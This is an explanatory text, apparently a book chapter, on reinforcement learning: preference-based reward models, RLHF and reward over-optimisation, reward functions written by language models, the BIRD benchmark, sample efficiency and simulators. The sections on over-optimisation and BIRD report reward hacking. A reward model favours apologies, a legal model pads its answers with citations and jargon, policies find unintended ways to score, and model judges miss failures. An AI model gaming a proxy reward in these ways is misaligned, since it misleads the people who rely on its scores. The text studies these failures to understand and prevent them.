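People can easily say which of two attempts by a one-legged robot looks more like a backflip, even though a backflip is hard to demonstrate on the robot and a photograph of the landing wouldn't specify the movement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward. Earlier researchers had also used comparisons, but on much simpler tasks.

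Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts and learns from the reward model's predictions, a person compares pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the reward model learns to predict the person's choices. The formula for these predictions comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards in clip A, and σ is the sigmoid function.

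Suppose clip A shows the Humanoid taking a long stride that ends in a wobble, and clip B shows a short, steady step. The reward model gives them totals of 1.5 and 0.5, so it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability σ(1), or 73%. If the person chooses B instead, training lowers R(A) and raises R(B), each in proportion to 0.73, the probability the model gave to the clip the person rejected. If the two totals could move independently, a step size of 1 would change them to 0.77 and 1.23, and the predicted preference for A would fall to 39%. If the person had chosen A, the correction would have been proportional to only 0.27.

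The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so if the clips have the same length, adding 5 to the reward on every step does not change it. It could change the best policy, though, because a fall that ends the episode would forfeit more reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the learned rewards to an average of zero. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes get even obvious comparisons wrong.

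Agents trained with 700 human judgements per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Each judgement took three to five seconds, so each task needed less than an hour of human work. The seven Atari games required 5,500 judgements each, and the results were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than a standard agent trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

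Training the backflip took 900 human judgements and less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues supplied those judgements themselves, and each standard-task result with human feedback comes from a single run, so the exact scores are less reliable than the general finding.

They also tested having people judge only clips from the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. As with Singh's classifier, the learned reward became unreliable once the policy behaved in ways the reward's training data didn't cover.

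### Human feedback for language models

The same method works for language models, where people compare two answers to a prompt instead of two clips. It is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual arrangement, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it and PPO updates the policy. As in GRPO, a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. The policy maximises the average of

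reward − λ log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y under the current policy, and π₀(y) is its probability under the reference model. If an answer is four times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the logarithm ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) is 1.39. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) e^(reward/λ).

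The penalty is there because of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score continues to rise while the answers get worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers. The first two are common, with a probability of 49% each, and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, at 2%, and has a quality of only 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward. Suppose that the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The best policy then depends on λ as follows:

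| Penalty λ | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones when the penalty is moderate, but a weak penalty leads it mostly to replace good answers with the bad one. The reward model's flaw is very hard to notice before training because the bad answer is so rare.

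### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

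They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-n closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and at d = 5 the whole gain is gone. For PPO the formula is d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

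For quality to fall, the errors must be concentrated in the answers that optimisation favours. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be 2 points better than average, so higher-scoring answers are still better on average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point with a reward model that is wrong by a constant, which does no harm because the ranking of the answers stays the same.

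A larger policy didn't make the problem worse. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold scores. With the hand-written rewards that Pan and colleagues studied, by contrast, larger networks often did more harm. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so I wouldn't conclude that learned rewards are safe with more capable policies.

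In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the role of data. They derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning resembles picking the best of many random draws, where each doubling of the number of draws helps less than the one before. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the reference model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the comparisons therefore justifies raising K by only about 0.69.

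They tested the role of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95–99% of the variation in the best gold score. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, the 500-fold increase in data across this range would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a formula with log M rather than √log M fitted almost as well, but both fitted much better than formulas proportional to M or √M. The experiments used best-of-n and an idealised form of training with a KL penalty, so the formula has not yet been tested with real policy training or human judgements.

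Recent training runs give examples of these errors. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the policy kept producing apologies until training collapsed. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO on a proxy reward. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points.

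### How much the penalty helps

The KL penalty prevents some of this damage, but researchers disagree about how useful it is. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. When policies had moved equally far from their starting point, those trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it leaves the faulty reward unchanged. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the penalty limits how much the policy can learn, and proposes penalising large gradients instead, to steer training towards policies that the reward model scores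 accurately. Some large training runs have dropped the penalty, notably where fixed rules compute the reward.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the policy directly on the comparisons without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

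The more direct remedy is to collect new judgements of the current policy's behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

### Reward functions written by language models

A reward model is a network whose judgements are hard to inspect. A reward function in code is easier to read and correct, and since 2023 language models have been able to write one. The best-known early system is Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, which used GPT-4 in a loop:

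1. Propose: GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. Train: PPO trains a policy on each one that runs without errors.
3. Evaluate: a separate measure of success, such as whether the robot completed the task, ranks the policies.
4. Revise: GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

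Each search for a reward function in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) had five rounds. In one example round, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

Eureka's rewards did better than expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The training settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task over five searches and keep the best. Without the record of individual reward terms, its average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

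The loop matters because a language model often can't write a good reward from a description alone. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave Gemini 3 a description of the true reward that was probably more detailed than a real user could provide. For an insulin-dosing task, the reward it wrote had an agreement score of only 0.21 with the true one, where 1 means that both rank all attempts identically. The score was 0.84 when a language model instead used the same description to compare imagined outcomes and a program fitted the weights to those comparisons. For a simple goal, maximising average traffic speed, writing the reward directly worked perfectly.

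Eureka's success measure can also miss how the agent succeeded. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, asked for a humanoid that walks up to a package and gently pushes it to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package there. Their system, RDA, uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. The model divides the instruction into subtasks, checks video of the policy and explains which subtasks failed. RDA's policy pushed the package as instructed. RDA also scored higher than Eureka for following instructions on four humanoid tasks, but another vision-language model assigned those scores and may miss some of the same errors as the first.

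### Comparing the methods in BIRD

By 2026 there were many variations on Eureka, each tested with its own language model, training settings and tasks. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellows programme published the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD), which implements 14 of these variations in one program. It defines each method as a list of settings, so methods that share a step also share its code.

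The researchers compared six methods on up to 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and nearly every search involved training 40 policies. The tasks came from four collections: MuJoCo (simple moving robots), Meta-World (a robot arm handling objects), Assistax (a robot caring for a patient) and HumanoidBench (a humanoid walking and crawling). REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards instead of only the best one, did best overall. None of the other five methods was consistently better than the other four.

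They also tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and a third method, CARD, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by whether the policy completed the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of the exchange

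Tips on reward design and access to the simulator's source code were among the 26 choices without a clear benefit. They may still help, since effects varied widely between tasks and the researchers tested only one set of language models.

Combining simple changes improved on RDA. The researchers tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and arrived at a method called ERA-U. A variant, ERA-S, ranks rewards using the benchmark's measure instead of a vision-language model. ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, even when the tasks used to develop them were excluded.

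More rounds of revision improved the policies but didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's hand-written reference reward. Across 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, the distance from the reference reward fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Closeness to the reference reward didn't predict a better policy either. As in inverse reinforcement learning, quite different rewards can lead to equally good behaviour.

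### What the judges can see

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, so two BIRD researchers watched 257 clips and rated how fully each policy had completed its task. For most clips they also rated how natural the behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the clips were in the same order by rating as by score.

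| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations seem to have opposite causes. On HumanoidBench, the raters saw faults that the reference reward did not reflect. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. The researchers also wrote two simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much. The fault therefore lies in the reference reward and not just in odd policies that training happened to produce.

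On Assistax, the measurements revealed failures that the raters missed. From the camera's distance, the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the patient, so a plausible pose looked like success. Force is even harder to see. One policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object and enough to cause severe pain.

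Only two people rated the clips, and both helped to write the paper. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. On the clips that both rated, their rankings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The HumanoidBench figure comes from only two tasks, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.47. Even so, two raters are enough to establish that hopping backwards is not normal walking.

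Replacing the human raters with a vision-language model doesn't solve the problem. On policies with high benchmark scores, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on such a model therefore gets less reliable guidance as its policies improve. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving the model measurements along with the video, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed. Someone still has to know which measurements matter and check that the video shows the result. During the study, the model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only when people watched the clips.

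## Why trial and error needs so much data

Even with a good reward, an agent may need an enormous amount of experience. The walking policy of Atwi and colleagues took about 300 million environment steps to train, even though it received a reward at every step. Learning is harder still when the reward arrives only on success. Several causes contribute, and simple calculations show how large the effect of each can be.

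### The information in a pass-or-fail reward

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its episodes, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average this many bits per episode:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Episodes per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
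| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, nearly every episode ends in a predictable failure, which gives the agent almost no information. A success carries about 10 bits, but it happens only once in 1,000 episodes on average. An agent that almost always succeeds also gets very little information from each episode, because success is then the predictable outcome.

A demonstration can contain far more information than a scalar reward. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, and only one sequence works. An expert who shows that sequence once supplies 20 bits.

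The figures in the table are upper limits, and a learning rule may extract less. They apply only to a single pass-or-fail reward per episode. The Humanoid receives a reward on every step. Its observations also contain information about how its body moves, but REINFORCE does not learn to predict that movement.

### Finding the first success

Without a demonstration, the agent has to find the sequence by guessing. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so an agent choosing at random needs about a million episodes on average to succeed once. This agrees with the formula, which gives about 0.00002 bits per episode at that success rate, or 21 bits over a million episodes. With 30 choices instead of 20, the average wait is about a billion episodes.

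Until the first success, the reward gives the agent nothing to learn from. If a wrong choice ended the episode immediately, the agent could correct that choice on the next attempt. In a task with 20 choices between two options, about half of its first guesses would be wrong, so it would succeed on roughly the 11th episode. Rewards for partial progress can reduce the number of episodes needed by a similar amount.

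Atari games are more forgiving because many different sequences of moves lead to the same place, but the sequences can be much longer. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, estimate that an agent needs about 70 decisions to reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. In Private Eye, a detective game, getting a gun takes about 600 decisions in the right order. The goal in Freeway is simple, but the player scores only by getting all the way across a busy road, and *DyMoDreamer* (2025) notes that a random policy will almost certainly never score within the amount of play a standard benchmark allows.

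### Noise and delay

An agent that succeeds some of the time still has to tell small improvements from luck. Suppose one policy succeeds in 50% of episodes and a slightly different one in 51%. After n episodes of each, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about √(0.5 / n). For the true difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

n = 0.5 / 0.005² = 20,000 episodes of each policy

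A difference of ten percentage points would need only 200 of each. Policy-gradient methods don't test every change in this way, but their estimates contain the same noise, and PPO is designed to keep each change small.

Long episodes make it harder to measure the effect of any one action, because all the other actions add noise to the total reward. Suppose an episode has 1,000 actions, each of which adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, and the agent sees only the total at the end. Choosing correctly on the first step raises the expected total by 2 over choosing wrongly. But the other 999 actions give the total a standard deviation of about 32, so the agent needs about 4,000 episodes before that difference equals two standard errors. With only 10 actions per episode, it needs 36.

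The number of episodes needed therefore grows in proportion to their length. Since each episode also has more steps, the total number of environment steps grows with the square of the length, from 360 in the short task to about 4 million in the long one. If the agent saw the effect of each action immediately, it could find the better option by trying each one once. A critic removes some of this noise, but it has to learn its own estimates from the same experience.

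### Data that depend on the agent

Because the agent collects its own data, a bad habit also determines what it can learn next.

Irpan suggests how this might have happened to the simulated cheetah that learned to run on its back. Among its early random movements, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the cheetah began to fall forward every time. It then learned to turn the fall into a flip with one strong push, which earned a little more. Once it was landing on its back in almost every episode, learning to move from there was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

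Suppose the cheetah must take five unusual actions in a row to get up, and its current policy takes each with a probability of 1%. The chance of the full sequence starting at any given step is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. With 1,000 steps per episode, the cheetah would get up about once in ten million episodes. Its first clumsy steps would probably earn less reward than its well-practised slide, so training would make them even rarer.

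### Sample counts in the 2010s

In 2018 Irpan used results from leading laboratories to argue that deep reinforcement learning was "horribly sample inefficient". The best example was Rainbow, a 2017 algorithm that added several improvements to DQN. Its median score over 57 Atari games reached human level after about 18 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is 83 hours of play for each game, whereas most people learn to play an Atari game within minutes. The previous record was 70 million frames. The 2015 version of DQN hadn't reached human level after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

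Agents learning to control simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps, even though they usually received the exact position and speed of every joint and didn't have to interpret images. DeepMind's parkour agents, which learned to run over obstacles, trained on 64 workers for more than 100 hours. Irpan estimated this at 6,400 CPU-hours, assuming each worker was one processor.

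Irpan blamed the need for so much data on the method's generality. An algorithm that assumes almost nothing about its task has to learn from experience what an engineer could have built in. A standard search program easily beat DQN at Atari by using the game emulator to look ahead, and in 2012 a planning method controlled simulated robots in nearly real time with no training. Irpan acknowledged that neither comparison was fair, because both methods had access to an exact simulator.

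He also acknowledged that games provide experience so easily that the amount may not matter. Many researchers chose to use more data. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, found that the largest Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion in about five years. Ninety billion frames is equivalent to 47.6 years of continuous play.

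### How the need for data fell

Dorner also compared how many frames successive algorithms needed to reach the same score. On Atari, the number halved every 10 to 18 months. For simulated robots, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the agent received exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months when it learned from images.

These trends in sample efficiency can't continue for long. If one of them did, a simulated walker would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years. The estimates also come from published training curves, and early researchers had little reason to use fewer samples, so some of the apparent progress may reflect a change in priorities. Other researchers improved Rainbow's sample efficiency more than tenfold just by retuning it to learn from little data.

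Nearly all the gains came from off-policy algorithms, which can reuse old experience. DQN makes one update for every four environment steps and draws 32 stored transitions each time, so it uses each transition about eight times on average. The tuned versions of Rainbow mainly updated more often, using up to 32 times as much computation per sample.

The replay ratio is the number of updates per environment step. DQN's is 0.25. A high ratio can make the network overfit the little experience it has, and *R2R2* (2026) explains that standard off-policy algorithms usually go no higher than 1 for this reason. Some recent algorithms go up to about 20. To prevent overfitting, they use methods such as combining several value networks or switching off random parts of a network during training. Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), a much larger 2023 descendant of DQN, works best at a ratio of 8 and periodically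 resets some of its layers.

Another approach is to learn a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next. The agent can then practise or plan with the model's predictions, as the Dreamer algorithms do. The model learns from every observation, including those that come with no reward, but this approach requires more computation. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) combined PPO with a world model and reached the same success rates as plain PPO in fewer real steps, but training needed additional graphics cards.

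### Rewards for exploring

Replay and world models can't supply experience of states the agent has never reached, so an exploration bonus gives the agent extra reward for visiting unfamiliar ones. A common form is c / √N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. As the bonus for familiar states shrinks, the agent tries new ones, even if the task has not yet given it any reward.

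Counting visits to each screen doesn't work when almost every screen is slightly different. Curiosity methods instead reward the agent when it wrongly predicts what happens next. Irpan knew of no exploration method that helped consistently across environments and doubted one would appear soon.

A bonus may reward changes the agent does not cause, such as passing traffic. Wayfarer, an agent Lintunen and Machado built in 2026, tries to avoid this by training a network to identify which action led from one screen to a later one. To do this, the network has to rely on what the agent can influence. Wayfarer uses what the network learns to develop skills for moving between distant parts of a game. It can choose a whole skill as a single decision, which also helps with credit assignment because there are fewer decisions to credit or blame.

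In Private Eye, one of these skills led to the gun after about 56 hours of play, or 6% of the 200 million training frames. On ten of the hardest Atari games, Wayfarer's median score after 100 million frames was 2.5 times that of a version without skills. However, the mean score was only 21% higher, and each game had only three runs. In Pitfall!, neither Wayfarer nor any of the three established agents it was compared with scored above zero.

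### Two hours of Atari

The usual test of sample efficiency is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, so an agent gets a little under two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human reference player.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first algorithm to exceed the human score on this benchmark, with a mean of 194% and a median of 109%. It builds on DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search through possible moves before acting. MuZero trains this model only to predict rewards, values and good moves. With two hours of data, that training wasn't enough, and MuZero's median score was 23%.

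EfficientZero makes three changes:

- The model's prediction of the next state has to match what the network computes from the next real screen. Each step then provides a few hundred numbers to learn from instead of little more than a reward.
- The model predicts the total reward over the next several steps, not the reward on each one. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to predict exactly which frame will cost the point.
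- The current model re-estimates the value of old experience, because what the agent did next at the time may no longer be what it would do now.

DQN had similar scores on these games, with a mean of 220% and a median of 96%, but used 500 times as much data as EfficientZero. That 500-fold reduction is about nine halvings between DQN's 2015 paper and EfficientZero, or one every nine months, which is slightly faster than Dorner's estimates for the full set of 57 games.

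Progress on the benchmark's scores has since been slower. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the mean to 243% and the median to 129%. It also extended the method to simulated robots, using 50,000 to 200,000 interactions per task. The method still held the Atari record in July 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). DyMoDreamer, a world-model method published two months later, reached a mean of 157% and a median of 71%.

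Recent gains can also require much more computation. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates. This raised the average over the middle half of the results from 84% of the human level to 96%, but took about eight times the computation. Making a single network about five times as large took even more computation and lowered the score to 72%. To save computation, they ran every version at a replay ratio of 2, so none of these scores is the best that BBF can do.

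The averages hide large differences between games. EfficientZero V2 beat the human reference in 15 of the 26 games. It scored about 14 times the human level in Breakout and 12 times in Demon Attack, and these two games account for roughly 40% of its mean. It reached only 5% of the human level in Seaquest and 0.1% in Private Eye, and never scored in Freeway. Two hours of play are therefore enough for many games with frequent rewards, but not for games where the first reward is hard to find.

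When steps are easy to collect, researchers use many more of them. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) compared learning rules over 10 million steps on each of 28 simulated control tasks. Even with that many steps, PPO's performance collapsed on a humanoid running task.

### Are people a fair comparison?

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that the human scores in Atari 100k come from professional players, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the standard as a person's performance after two hours with a game. The agent gets a similar amount of playing time, but it starts with random weights, while even someone new to a game already knows that ladders are for climbing and that spikes are dangerous.

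*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. The researchers changed the appearance of a simple platform game but not its rules, so that players could no longer recognise the objects. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish the original and 6,500 for the altered version. A curiosity-driven agent needed about 4 million for each, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed on the original and 600 times as many on the altered version.

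In a larger game, which 120 people played in each version, the effect was stronger:

| Version of the game | Average time |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks of various colours | 7.7 minutes |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 minutes |

Players of the last version died about 40 times on average, compared with 3 in the original, and moved almost at random. Many gave up, so the game was probably harder than the average indicates.

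Prior knowledge clearly explains part of the human advantage, but we can't tell from these experiments how much, because even in the hardest version players knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. The comparison with people is therefore a poor test of a learning rule on its own. It is a fairer test of a complete system, because a user who needs a task done usually doesn't care whether the system learned a skill while doing it or beforehand.

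Pretraining, or training a network on other data first, can give an agent prior knowledge. If it raises the initial success rate from 0.1% to 10%, a pass-or-fail reward carries about 40 times as much information per episode. A pretrained language model may also infer the rules of a new game without changes to its weights.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests this with unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It counts an agent's actions and compares the total with that of people playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) explains that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets about a quarter of the credit for a level. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best system in an early preview with six games was a reinforcement learning agent with an action efficiency of 12.58%.

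Pretrained models have since done much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the benchmark's standard software (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*) and 99.9% with a different setup (EconoTimes, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in December, also with a non-standard setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). A pretrained system can therefore learn new games in about as few actions as a person.

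Some of the human advantage on these games may have come from vision. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of them in text. An earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cleared every level of the text versions, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. Five games are a small sample, and some of the spatial puzzles had no exact equivalent in text.

Counting actions also leaves out the money spent, which was $26,000 for the 62.7% run, or roughly $470 a game. The count excludes all the text the model learned from before its first move, just as it excludes everything a human player learned before playing.

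## Simulators as the source of experience

Most of the agents described so far collected their experience in a simulator or a video game. One advantage of a simulator is that it can supply the 300 million training steps for a walking policy far sooner than a physical robot could.

### What a simulator provides

A simulator can run thousands of copies of the same robot at once and use the experience from all of them to train a single policy. When a simulated robot falls, the program resets it by overwriting a few dozen numbers, whereas someone has to pick up a physical robot and perhaps repair it. The program can also start an episode from any state. Popov and colleagues used this to let their robot arm begin close to a finished stack of bricks.

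Simulators are useful for training because an untrained policy fails constantly, and simulated failures do no harm. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) lets simulated cars continue after a crash and collect further penalties.

The simulator also stores the exact position and speed of every object, which makes many rewards easy to calculate. The reward for these cars has three terms: +1 for coming within two metres of the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. To detect a collision, the program checks whether two rectangles overlap. On a real street, it would have to infer collisions from cameras and other sensors, and would sometimes be wrong.

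After 24 hours of training on one graphics card, the cars reached their goals 99.8% of the time in 10,000 traffic scenes they had not trained on. About 0.44% of the cars collided. Each scene lasts at most nine seconds, so this is at least one collision for every 34 minutes of driving. The policy is therefore much better suited to populating a simulator than to driving a real car.

### One training loop on a graphics card

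A graphics card applies the same calculation to thousands of numbers at once. This makes it well suited to running neural networks and to simulating thousands of robots in parallel, since the same physics equations apply to each robot.

*Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional arrangement, in which the main processor (CPU) calculates the physics, observations and rewards, while the graphics card runs and trains the network. On every step, the actions have to travel to the CPU and the observations back to the graphics card. These transfers are slow, and each chip waits while the other works. With 4,096 robots simulated in parallel, 300 million environment steps require about 73,000 round trips.

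Newer simulators, such as NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, also run the physics on the graphics card. One training loop then works as follows:

1. The policy reads a table with one row of observations per robot and produces a table of actions.
2. The physics program calculates the forces and contacts and moves every robot forward by one step.
3. The reward function calculates one reward per robot from the new positions and speeds.
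4. The program resets every robot that has fallen by overwriting its row with a starting position.
5. After a number of these steps, PPO estimates the advantages, updates the network and discards the batch.

All the tables stay in the card's memory, so no data has to be sent back and forth. Joshi and colleagues say this has cut training for multi-task policies from days or weeks on thousands of CPU cores to hours on one card.

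To convert simulator speed into years of experience, suppose that 4,096 robots each advance 25 steps per second of computing time, and that the policy makes 50 decisions per second of simulated time. Then

4,096 × 25 / 50 = 2,048 seconds of experience per second

This equals 2,048 days of experience per day, or about 5.6 years. At that rate, the 300 million steps for the walking policy of Atwi and colleagues would take 49 minutes instead of 69 days. Each simulated robot moves at half real-time speed, so the whole gain comes from simulating many robots at once.

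Jia, Cao and colleagues (*UniLab*, 2026) dispute the common assumption that efficient training requires simulating physics on the GPU. Their system simulates robots on the CPU and trains the network on the GPU. With PPO, it was about as fast as a system that ran entirely on the GPU, and every run took between 109 and 121 minutes. PPO needs data from the current policy, so it has to alternate between collecting data and learning.

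Off-policy methods such as SAC can learn from stored experience while the CPU collects more. With methods that allow this overlap, training on three humanoid tasks was 3.3 to 11 times as fast as with existing systems on the same workstation. When Jia and colleagues moved the physics to the graphics card but kept the rest of their software, each cycle took longer because simulation and learning competed for the same chip. The comparison with existing systems used other teams' software largely as published, so some of the speed-up may come from better software. Even so, the results suggest that training speed depends on how little time the chips sit idle, and that running everything on a single chip is only one way to reduce idle time.

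### Exact simulators and self-play

For a board game or a video game, the simulator is the environment itself. A chess program that applies the rules correctly gets the result of every move right, so whatever works in training also works in a match. The same is true of many software tasks, where the agent runs real code. Simulators of physics and traffic are only approximate.

A two-player game also needs an opponent. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent, so it improves whenever the agent does. The agent therefore wins about half of its games, which is the rate at which a win-or-lose reward carries the most information. Against a fixed opponent that was much stronger or weaker, nearly every game would have the same result.

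DeepMind's AlphaZero is the classic example. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero the rules of each game but no human games or advice. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, a search plays out many possible continuations. The search favors moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions and that it has rarely tried.

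The share of the search spent on each move is usually a better guide to which move to play than the network's initial probabilities. Training therefore moves the network's probabilities towards those shares, and its predicted result towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then makes the next search better for both players. The search needs an exact simulator to compute where each imagined move would lead.

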